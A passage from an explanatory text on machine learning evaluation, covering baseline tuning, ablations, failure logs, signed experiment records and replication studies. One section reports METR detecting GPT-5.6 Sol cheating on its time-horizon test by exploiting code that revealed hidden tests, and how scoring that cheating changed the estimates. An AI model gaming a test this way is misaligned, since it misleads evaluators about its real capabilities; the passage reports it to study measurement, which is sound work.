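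One of their main examples is the LSTM, a type of text-processing network that dates from 1997. By 2017, researchers had published several newer designs with better scores. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned the LSTM and two of its rivals with the same automatic software and compared versions of about the same size. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives their results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

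| Design | Earlier published result at a similar size | Result after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning reversed the ranking. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily during development. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a difference of 1.0 was large enough to trust. The LSTM's lead over the automated design is 1.4, only slightly above that threshold. The LSTM also led on a second collection but tied with the highway network on a third, and the researchers couldn't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the newer designs were no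 better than to the claim that they were worse. In parallel work, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) also found that a well-tuned ordinary LSTM could beat the newer designs.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search for them. Papers in the field often claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods on three image datasets, using the same underlying network for every method. For each method, they ran 50 rounds of automatic tuning, chose the settings on data separate from the test set, and averaged ten training runs.

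Most of the claimed progress disappeared. On photographs of birds, the 2006 method found a correct first match for 68.1% of images, the highest of all 14 methods. On the other two sets, the best newer method was ahead by 3 to 4 percentage points, a real gain but far smaller than the papers had claimed.

Musgrave and colleagues traced part of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper that implemented the older methods badly. It used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set one important value at 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later authors copied its low scores without rerunning the methods. Some also switched to a stronger network. One widely cited paper compared its method on a newer network with rivals on an older one. The newer network scored 7.6 points higher on the bird photographs before any training on them. In another case, the published code contained a step that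 added about 2 points, which the paper didn't mention.

Equal conditions can also make a comparison unfair, because each method needs a chance to work under conditions that suit it. One method did poorly in the main comparison, which processed 32 images at a time, but matched the others on the bird photographs when the researchers processed 256 at a time.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a model with 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters the same for almost every version because they thought a useful change should work without special tuning. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas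 that came from the same codebase.

An inventor could object that the fixed settings suited the baseline, or that the team had implemented the idea wrongly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct. To test the objection about settings, the researchers tried 25 configurations of one unsuccessful variant. This reduced its prediction error from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer reached 2.182. This supports their view, but tuning might have helped other variants more.

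*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It again used one set of hyperparameters, and it averaged accuracy over 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The baseline scored 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between seeds. Six modifications improved on it by more than two standard deviations, but only two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters on all three attempts.

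Even the surviving result is less certain than it looks. The corrected calculation assumes the variation between seeds is known exactly, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it from three baseline runs. They also report a test that allows for this uncertainty, based on three runs of the best modification. Its p-value is 0.0053, above the threshold of about 0.0026 required when correcting for 19 comparisons. This weakens the case for any particular winner and strengthens their main conclusion that most modifications don't carry over.

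### Ablating a capability claim

Evaluators can apply the same designs to a claim about what a model can do. The parts they ablate are the test conditions, such as the harness, tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts. This usually takes less compute than ablating a training method because it doesn't require retraining the model.

Two settings for each of these four conditions give 16 combinations, but only eight need to be run because the number of attempts doesn't require separate runs. If the model makes five independent attempts at every task, the evaluator can calculate both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once from the same results.

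The sample text in STREAM shows why it helps to report the effect of each change separately. Its fictional model gains 11.1 points when it is allowed both to work for longer and to submit the best of five answers, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the extra time. The developer could fix this by also reporting the average score of the five longer attempts.

Test conditions often depend on each other, like the code tool and its instructions in the earlier example. An agent with a small budget may run out before it can benefit from a search tool. An evaluator who tests the tool only at that budget would conclude that it doesn't help, and could badly underestimate what the system can do with a larger budget. Similarly, a low score after removing a tool doesn't show that the model is harmless without it, because someone could make up for the missing tool with a better prompt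 or more attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored differently under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and verifies scores, reported 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on its provider adapter harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapter uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works.

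ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, for the same model on the same benchmark, so the 37.2-point difference shows that the choice of harness greatly affected this model's score. The difference can't come from a newer model, and it is much too large to plausibly be noise.

The two scores don't show which feature of the adapter was responsible. Finding out would require removing the features one at a time and, ideally, also adding each one to the standard harness. Adding them matters because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement. If two features overlap, removing either might leave the score near 100% and make both look unnecessary. Similarly, two settings nearly tripled OpenAI's earlier score, but the scores before and after don't show how much each setting contributed.

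The two Astra scores also don't show whether the adapter helps Astra more than it would help other models. Finding out would take at least four scores, with Astra and a rival each tested on both harnesses. If both models gained equally, the adapter would be a generally better way to run the test. If only Astra gained, the advantage would depend on the combination of model and harness. Until someone runs that comparison, the standard score is better for ranking models, and the 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software designed for it.

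### Whether language models can plan ablations

Choosing which parts to test takes judgement, and authors may overlook the ablation a sceptic would most like to see. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can help. In one task, which covers 83 papers and 230 ablations, a model reads a paper up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations, which the benchmark compares with those the authors ran. In the other, which covers 350 ICLR submissions, a model reads the complete submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with the reviewers' requests.

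GPT-5.4, the best model in the latest version of the study, found 45% of the expected ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched an expected ablation. Abramovich and Chechik also asked ten machine learning doctoral students to do the first task for one paper each. The students scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of expected ablations found with the share of proposals that were correct. The students were more selective, while models tended to propose a fixed number of ablations regardless of the paper.

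Models were better at suggesting what to remove than what to change. The changes they proposed were often different hyperparameter values rather than meaningful substitutes for a central part of the method. They could therefore help more with leave-one-out tests than with replacement tests, which take more knowledge of the field.

The benchmark counts a proposal as wrong if the authors or reviewers didn't think of it, which could penalise good ideas. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the authors' ablations and only seven of the others were valuable, so the scoring seems to miss few good suggestions. The reviewers' requests were also mostly sensible, since authors accepted them in 41 of 50 papers. The scores are still approximate because language models matched the proposals, and their matches agreed only moderately with those of human judges.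 Stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist and may do better. For now, an author could reasonably use a model's list as a reminder but shouldn't assume it is complete.

### What ablations can't show

An ablation compares a system with a few altered versions of itself. If every removal lowers the score, each part is contributing something, but a completely different design might still do better. Krishnamachari makes this point and adds that the result applies only to the benchmark used. Zhao and colleagues found that how harmful a modification appears can also depend on the measure. One modification made their model's prediction error on ordinary text only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, yet its accuracy on the 12 tests fell by 16 percentage points.

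Results at one scale also don't reliably predict results at another. Of the 12 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tried at 3 billion parameters, three failed to train. The other nine changed the score in the same direction as they had in the smaller model, but the ranking of the seven promising ones changed so much that the smaller model's results were no help in choosing between them. The largest models are many times bigger than either of these, so a developer that tests its ideas only on small models can't be sure which parts will matter in the final one.

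Developers do this because repeating a large training run is often too expensive. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, each run took about 16 hours on eight processors at the smaller size and three days on two machines at the larger one. Testing every combination of their 19 modifications would take 2¹⁹ = 524,288 runs. A developer that has spent months training its best model is unlikely to retrain it without one data source just to measure what that source contributed.

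Disabling a part of the finished model takes less compute than retraining without it, but only shows how much that model relies on the part. Lipton and Steinhardt regard ablation as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and suggest studying a system's errors or checking whether it still works under changed conditions. These methods can reveal a lot about how a model behaves, but they usually can't show how much of a gain came from one part of its training. A developer that can't afford the training run needed to measure this can still claim that the whole system works, but it should say that the part's contribution is unknown.

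## What failure logs add to a published result

Even a paper with careful ablations describes only the runs its authors chose to write up. Readers can't see the crashed runs, the abandoned ideas or the repeat that came out worse, so they can't tell how long the team searched for its result. A failure log, or ledger, records these runs too, so readers can see what the team did as well as what it intended to do in any time-stamped plan.

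### What a log should contain

Each log entry covers one run. It needs a start time and an identifier that other documents can cite. It should also give the full configuration, including the code version. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, recorded a hash of the editable files each run started from. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. It changes if the file changes, so two runs with the same hash started from identical editable files.

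The team should write down its reason for a run before starting it, because afterwards it is easy to describe a lucky guess as a prediction. When the run ends, the log entry should give the score and link to the raw output, so that someone else can score it again.

The team then records a decision. Wong's system marks a run as kept if it beat the best score so far, discarded if it worked but didn't beat that score, and invalid if it produced no usable score. A discarded run is evidence about the idea it tested, while an invalid run may show only that a server was faulty. For an invalid run, the team should also record the cause of failure, or that the cause is unknown. Any run behind a published number should be linked to that claim.

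Suppose a team reports that its coding agent solves 58% of the 200 tasks in a benchmark, and the team's failure log has five entries.

| Run | Started | Configuration | Reason for the run | Tasks solved and raw output | Decision | Cause of failure | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 3 March, 09:10 | Prompt A, 50 steps, seed 1 | Baseline | 104 of 200 (r1.txt) | Kept | | |
| r2 | 3 March, 14:25 | Prompt B, 50 steps, seed 1 | Shorter instructions may help | 109 of 200 (r2.txt) | Kept | | |
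| r3 | 4 March, 09:05 | Prompt B, 100 steps, seed 1 | The agent often ran out of steps | 71 of 130 (r3.txt) | Invalid | Server ran out of memory | |
| r4 | 4 March, 11:40 | Prompt B, 100 steps, seed 1 | Repeat r3 after the crash | 106 of 200 (r4.txt) | Discarded | | |
| r5 | 5 March, 10:15 | Prompt B, 100 steps, seed 2 | r4 looked unlucky | 116 of 200 (r5.txt) | Kept | | "58%" in the abstract |

The last column links the headline score to r5. The team started five runs and finished four, of which r5 scored highest. Only the seed differs between r4 and r5, so a better estimate for that configuration is (106 + 116)/400 = 55.5%. The five-point gap between these two runs of 200 tasks could easily be luck. Judging by the reason given for r5, the team would probably not have rerun r4 if it had solved 116 tasks.

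This works only if the log is complete. If the team deleted r4, r5 would look like an ordinary repeat of the crashed run. A gap in the numbering would reveal the deletion, unless the team could renumber the runs.

### How to count a failed run

Before it crashed, r3 solved 71 of the 130 tasks it reached. Its score is 54.6% if the team leaves out the 70 tasks it never reached and 35.5% if the team counts them as failures. The team could avoid the problem by starting again, but evaluators can't always do that.

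METR faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's time horizon test. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR considers none of its three estimates robust, and the table shows how uncertain they were.

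| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of the interval is then 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

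If METR had published only the first estimate, readers could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule. With a full log, outsiders could also inspect the attempts, decide which ones count as cheating, and calculate their own estimate.

### Papers about negative results

Researchers can also report failures in a paper. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) calls a result negative when an experiment fails to show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. This includes new methods that don't beat the old ones and established methods that do worse than expected.

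Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers rely too heavily on whether a method beats the best published score, because that is easier to judge than the method's importance. Researchers therefore abandon methods that don't reach that score, and other teams waste time and computing power retrying them. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. They also link the preference for positive results to more false positives in the literature, and suspect that it discourages researchers from trying risky ideas or reimplementing other people's methods.

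The best score isn't always a meaningful achievement. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions (public machine learning contests) that found several in which the winner's improvement was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. They disclose that some of their own papers had been rejected for lacking competitive results.

One argument for publishing more negative results is convincing in principle, but it is hard to tell how much duplicated work publishing them would prevent. Its main example is GoogLeNet and VGG, image-recognition networks that two teams developed independently at about the same time. Both networks succeeded, so a better record of failures would not have prevented the overlap.

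A paper about a negative result is much easier to use than a log. Its authors can explain the failure and run extra experiments to find the cause. They need to do this because bad tuning alone may have made the method fail. But they write the paper afterwards and choose which failure to discuss, so readers still don't know how many other things the team tried. A log supplies that number but usually leaves readers to work out what the failures mean.

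Some conferences host workshops for negative results, including I Can't Believe It's Not Better at NeurIPS. An online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has had little activity in recent years.

### Open training logs

Training a large model can fail in expensive ways that outsiders rarely hear about. An early exception was the logbook Meta released in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its engineers had recorded broken hardware during training and their attempts to rescue the run when the model stopped improving. Meta's paper on the model reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The same year, BigScience, a research project coordinated by Hugging Face, kept a public chronicle while training its model BLOOM. The Allen Institute for AI has since published training logs with its OLMo models.

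Marin, an open lab that trains language models, aims to share its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and opens a public discussion page for every experiment. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* pairs many of these pages with the run data and a short conclusion, such as which tokenizer (the software that splits text into pieces for the model) worked best. People curate this list by hand, so readers who want to count every attempt need to check the individual pages.

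The training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows what outsiders can learn from failure logs. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one researcher kept the run going all summer on about 6.4 trillion tokens, making several corrections and changing the model's architecture along the way. Google supplied the hardware and uses the story to promote it, but Marin's own records also describe the difficulties.

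During about the first 70,000 steps, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) spiked far more often than it had with Marin's smaller model. Marin recalls that some outsiders following the run thought it was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable. In its public run report, Marin describes trying several remedies, such as limiting the size of each update and skipping unusual steps. None seemed to make much difference, and the loss later spiked again and didn't fully recover.

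Marin's records include the remedies that didn't work, which a conventional paper might have left out. They also show that other teams can't repeat this run just by copying the final configuration, because Marin changed the configuration during training. But the records can't show whether any one remedy helped a little, since Marin didn't train an identical copy without it.

Accounts written after a run are less reliable than logs kept during it. Marin also published a retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model that covers the team's mistakes. Marin warns that the retrospective may contain minor inaccuracies because it was written after the run, and refers readers to the underlying records for more detail.

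### Ledgers for automated research

Language models can now run a hundred or more small experiments overnight, most of which fail. *Negative Result Repository*, an undated blog post about a prototype tool, describes a session in which 18 of 21 experiments failed. The log had one line per experiment, with a code version, a score, a status and a short description. The model proposed a higher learning rate four times, and the change failed each time.

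The tool described in the post searches old failures for ones that resemble the next proposal and warns the model before it runs the experiment. Its developer tested it only on a session that had already finished. Its predictions can also be overconfident. It gave a change of optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's weights) a 0% chance of success because one earlier attempt had done badly, but that attempt may have failed only because the new optimiser needed a different learning rate.

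Wong built a stricter system in which the language model has no control over the log. The model proposes one change to a training script, and a worker program applies it and runs the training. A control program checks that the change affects only permitted files, reads the score, decides whether to keep the change and writes one entry in the log. Before each run, the control program creates a marker file, which it deletes after writing the entry. If the system crashes, the marker remains, and no new run can begin until someone records the failure.

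The 60 main ledgers cover 1,445 runs on six tasks. The control program kept 236 of the changes, or about one in six, discarded 662 that worked but brought no improvement, and marked 547 as invalid. Wong also ran two test campaigns with a logging system that recorded only valid runs. It omitted the 43 of 50 runs that failed, including all 30 in one campaign, whose empty log looked as if nobody had run anything. Wong chose the two campaigns to cover different failure rates, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much a typical log omits.

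The ledgers also exposed a flawed comparison. Wong expected the model to repeat fewer bad ideas if it could read a summary of earlier runs, and fewer still if it also saw the reasons behind them. In one set of runs, only one of three repeats showed this full pattern. The hashes showed that the system hadn't reset the training script between conditions in that repeat, so one condition started with improvements made in another. Without the hashes, Wong could easily have counted this repeat as support for the hypothesis.

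But a ledger that nobody is supposed to alter can still be deleted. In an earlier attempt at 15 of the campaigns, the training script again failed to reset. Wong reran all 15 under the same names, and the rerun scripts deleted the original ledgers. Wong discloses the deletion, but readers can no longer examine the original runs.

Zhou and Yu (*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, 2026) kept records of a project on how provincial funding guidelines changed over the years. The project had pre-registered a test and a condition under which the researchers would have to stop. When they ran the test on years of data they hadn't read before, the result met that condition. They withdrew the claim the test was meant to support and went back to revise the plan. The records preserve both the claim and the stopping condition, so a later paper can't quietly present a revised hypothesis as the original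 one.

Their system keeps one ledger for changes to the plan and another for failures and departures from the plan. Anyone who proposes a change must declare whether they have already seen the relevant results. If they have, the team must report the results under both the old and the new rules. Missing data gets one of four codes, which show whether the data should exist but doesn't, doesn't apply, hasn't arrived yet, or failed a check. This avoids the ambiguity of "N/A" in the NeurIPS checklist.

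In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a scorecard for claims rather than a log of runs. They fine-tuned 12 models across 761 runs to study whether the order and arrangement of training material matter. Of their 26 pre-registered claims, they graded 18 as supported, five as failed, two as untested and one as mixed. The effect in the mixed claim appeared as predicted but vanished when they controlled for the amount of training data. The introduction gives different totals, sixteen supported and six failed, so readers need the itemised list in the project's repository to check the count.

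Chen and colleagues also reran their most promising result, in which one order of training material had beaten another by 0.062. That was more than the 0.054 their design could reliably detect, so on its own it would have looked like a discovery. In two reruns, the difference was 0.010 and then −0.015.

Each of these projects is a demonstration by a single team that designed its own record-keeping and reported on it. They show that detailed logs are feasible and can catch mistakes. Zhou and Yu had no comparison group and do not claim that their system improves the research it records.

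### Checking logs during peer review

*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) proposes that authors submit logs of the experiments behind their main claims, so that reviewers could check a paper before a conference accepts it. The proposal is partly a response to the share of papers with public code, which has started to fall. Each log would identify the matching result in the paper and include the dataset size, model size, computing power used, training settings, loss over time and final scores.

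One or more reviewers would compare the logs with the paper. They might calculate from the number of training steps whether the authors used more data than they reported, or notice that the authors picked a lucky moment to stop training. The reviewers would rate the logs as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. The area chair would summarise their assessment, and the conference would publish the final rating with the paper. Authors could skip the check if they gave a good reason, such as private data or a theoretical paper.

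In a second step, authors would submit the model's outputs and the scoring code, and a reviewer would recalculate the scores. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on two examples of this step. The short script took about five minutes on average to check, and the longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. They didn't time anyone checking training logs, so it's less certain how long that would take.

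It is also unclear how carefully reviewers would read failure logs. When Hicsonmez and colleagues served as area chairs for recent computer vision conferences, 16 of the 74 submissions they handled included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, and neither indicated that the reviewer had checked it. Requiring reviewers to rate failure logs would make the logs harder to ignore, but reviewers could rate them after a quick glance.

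Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that the check won't catch forged logs, which are easy to produce with AI, or every leak of test answers into the training data. Another gap is that their proposal covers only the experiments in the paper, so the log of a winning run would match the paper even if the team had hidden 19 others. The check can confirm that a run happened as described, but reviewers would need the complete log to learn how many attempts preceded it.

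### Signed records

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want records to be hard to forge. A nonrepudiable result is one whose record the author can't later alter or deny. To show why this matters, they print two tables of plausible results, ask readers which is real, and then reveal that they made up both.

The K-Veritas tool works alongside the author's usual program. It saves what the program prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor and memory use every second. At the end, it reduces the complete record to a single hash and sends this to an outside service, which signs it with a secret key that the author never holds. The service never receives the data or the results. A reviewer or reader can then check the record with a public key, and the check fails if even one character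 has been changed.

Keita and Homan express the guarantee as

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash.

R is the record K-Veritas made, R\* is the record the author submits, and σ\* is its signature. The left side is the chance that a false record passes the check. This is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two records with the same hash, both of which are practically zero.

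The tool also notifies the service whenever a run ends, even if it failed or someone interrupted it, so the signed report can include the number of runs and how many the author kept. One published report, on a small language model that took 2 hours and 23 minutes to train, lists one run and no failures.

That count covers only the runs K-Veritas observed. A researcher could try 20 configurations without the tool, then rerun the best one with the same seed under observation. The report would list one run and no failures, and every number in it would be genuine. Keita and Homan acknowledge that runs outside the tool are a gap and suggest combining it with pre-registration.

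Other forgeries would also survive. An author could write a program that does heavy but pointless calculations and prints invented scores. K-Veritas can flag a crude version of this if the hardware activity doesn't fit the claim, but very short runs may not provide enough data to judge. An author who tampers with the operating system or the hardware's built-in software can feed the tool false measurements, and anyone who steals the service's key can sign anything. Keita and Homan respond that forgery would at least require more than editing a text file.

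They also describe a signed log for AI agents in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an early entry breaks every later link. No later hash covers the last entry, so the service has to sign it separately. Zhou and Yu had found this weakness in their own system, where someone could alter the last entry without failing either of their checks. They fixed it by adding a protected endpoint.

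Keita and Homan propose that conferences make signed records voluntary at first, then expected, and finally compulsory, over three to eight years. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard. They built the tool, so they have an interest in the standard's adoption. The tool's public registry held only 43 records when they described it.

### The costs of keeping and publishing logs

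Software can easily write a log, but people still have to read it. The K-Veritas report on the small language model draws on 7,200 hardware measurements. Most readers will want a summary, and whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out. Complicated systems also take time to set up. Zhou and Yu's protocol needed seven rounds of review before they could begin official observations. They argue that language models make record-keeping easy, but they didn't measure this.

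Failure logs probably create few confidentiality problems for most academic papers because, as Hicsonmez and colleagues argue, logs reveal less than code does. But a company's complete log raises the same security and commercial concerns as a full model report, and could also show competitors which ideas the company has already ruled out. The company can deposit a signed hash of the log without publishing it, then show the full log to an auditor, who can check that nobody has changed it.

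Failures without a known cause can mislead people. In one of Wong's experiments, all 120 runs failed when the language model had no access to its earlier results, compared with about 41% of runs when it did. Wong doesn't conclude that this access was essential, because a fault in the hardware or the experimental setup could have caused the failures. The ledger labels most of the crashes as runtime errors, which is accurate but doesn't explain them.

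Authors also get little credit for publishing failures. A team that discloses 20 attempts can look less competent than a rival that made just as many and reported one. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which publishing negative results benefits both society and competing researchers, provided competition isn't too fierce. AI research may not meet that condition. Conferences could help by asking reviewers not to penalise authors for a long log, and by counting a useful log as a contribution.

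### Whether logs improve later research

None of these studies shows that publishing logs makes later research better. Wong explicitly doesn't claim that ledgers help human auditors, and suggests planting errors in research records to see whether auditors find them faster with a ledger.

The closest evidence comes from Wong's experiments with language models. In 15 campaigns of 15 runs each, a model tried to improve a program that classifies signals from a scientific detector. Wong measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All the campaigns started at about 0.89. The average best score was 0.899 when the model couldn't see its earlier runs, 0.939 when it could read a summary of them, and 0.941 when it could also read the reasoning behind each one. Wong doesn't consider the difference between the last two scores meaningful. The same pattern didn't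 appear on a simpler task with artificial data.

In these experiments, the model read about its own recent work on the same problem. Another team reading the log months later would have different code and goals, and none of these studies tested whether the log would help such a team.

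## Replication of published papers by other teams

A complete log can show how a team got its result, but another team has to try the work to find out whether anyone else would get it. Many such attempts are part reproduction and part replication, because the second team works with whatever the first team released.

### What to settle before starting

Before seeing any results, the second team should decide which claim to test, how close its result must come to the published one, which of the authors' files it may use, how much time and computing power to use, whether it may ask the authors for help, and which verdicts it can reach.

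Researchers have taken very different approaches to replication. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to replicate 255 papers without looking at the original code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to replicate 22 highly cited papers and used the original code where it was public. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had AI agents try to replicate 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025.

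| Decision | Raff | Gundersen and colleagues | Salunkhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least 75% of the claims in the paper | As many experiments as time allowed, usually the most important first | One central result per paper |
| Tolerance | Depends on the type of claim | The same numbers, or different numbers that support the same conclusion | A threshold set in advance for each result |
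| Authors' files | Data but never code | Data, and code if public | Everything released |
| Effort | No fixed limit | 40 hours of work per paper | Up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip |
| Contact with authors | Emails about 50 papers | None | None |
| Verdicts | Replicated or not | Success, partial success, failure or no result | A score from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counted as reproduced |

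### How the tolerance decides the verdict

Whether a replication counts as a success can depend on the tolerance. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster and Raff measured 300 times, he counted a success because both figures have the same order of magnitude. He reasoned that speedups depend heavily on how efficiently each method is programmed. Under the 10% tolerance that he used as a last resort for other results, he would have needed a speedup of at least 630 times.

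He also expected a new algorithm to keep at least 90% of its reported wins over its rivals. For an algorithm that had reportedly won on 95% of tasks, the threshold should be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, but his paper gives it as 81%. A replication that won on 83% of tasks would therefore pass under the printed threshold when it should fail.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents redo statistical analyses from social science papers. The main results in such papers are coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. The team checked whether each new coefficient had the same sign as the published one, whether it was within 1.96 published standard errors of it, and how far off it was in percentage terms. The table applies these three checks to two invented results.

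| Published coefficient | Published standard error | New coefficient | Same sign? | Within 1.96 standard errors? | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes (1.75) | No (70% off) |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.47 | Yes | No (3.0) | Yes (6% off) |

The standard-error rule is lenient when the original estimate was imprecise, and the percentage rule ignores precision altogether.

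A result can also be within tolerance without supporting the paper's conclusion. Suppose a paper reports 79% accuracy for a new method and 78% for an old one, and a second team gets 77% for the new method. This is close to the published score, but the team can't tell whether the new method is better until it has run the old one too. If a paper claims an improvement, the team should run both methods.

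### Raff's 255 papers

Raff tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He made all the attempts himself between 2012 and 2017, mostly to add algorithms to his own software library. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and he found no sign that newer ones were harder to replicate.

He recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success at the usual 5% level. The strongest association was with readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation. He replicated every paper that he needed to read only once. Success was also more common for papers that specified their hyperparameters and for those that weren't mainly theoretical. He never replicated a paper that required a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant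 difference, but he never used their code.

Correcting for the 26 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0019. Two of the ten features no longer meet it: equations per page, which was associated with failure, and tables per page, which was associated with success. The result for readability is too strong to be chance, but it is partly circular, because a paper he struggled to implement would need more readings.

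Raff's replication attempts succeeded far more often when authors replied to him. He wrote to authors about 50 papers and replicated 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors whose methods work may also be more willing to answer questions, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Gundersen and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors. But the 84% covers only the 26 papers with replies, and the 63.5% already includes those papers.

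Another person might have succeeded with different papers. Raff replicated none of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness, and he warns that he isn't an expert in every topic. One success took him four and a half years of intermittent work, so he might eventually have replicated some of the 93 papers he counts as failures. He suggests studying how long replication takes, much as medical researchers study how long patients survive, instead of sorting papers into successes and failures.

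### What sharing code and data seems to achieve

Gundersen and colleagues started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

With so few papers, both percentages are very uncertain. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion in a small sample:

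(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 49% to 97% for six out of seven papers, and from about 15% to 58% for five out of 15. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06. The results suggest that papers with code are easier to reproduce, but they don't establish whether the advantage is small or large. They also don't show that releasing code makes papers easier to reproduce, because authors who release it may be more careful in other ways. Coakley and colleagues nevertheless use these two rates to estimate that 64% of papers from 2024 are reproducible.

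The comparison also depends on what counts as success. The totals of six and five include partial successes, where some experiments agreed with the paper and others didn't. Full successes alone were five of the seven papers with code and one of the 15 without. But these totals evidently count a paper as a full success if none of the completed experiments contradicted it, even when the team completed very few, in one case only one of ten. The paper-by-paper results label several of these cases as partial successes. If success required the team to complete every experiment and all of them to agree with the paper, none of the seven papers with code would pass, and one of the 15 without code would. When the team left experiments unfinished, it was usually because they ran out of time or found that part of the code was missing.

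Gundersen and colleagues couldn't reproduce any of the five papers whose description of the dataset didn't match the version online, or any of the four that didn't explain how the data was divided for training and testing. Poorly documented code seemed to do little harm, so they conclude that sharing code matters more than documenting it well. But poor documentation was mostly possible only in papers that shared code, and the team succeeded with nearly all of those, so this sample can't show how much the documentation matters.

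### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Researchers who want to publish replications can enter the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a volunteer effort that began at ICLR in 2018. It later became an independent annual event, and in 2026 NeurIPS made it an official track as an experiment.

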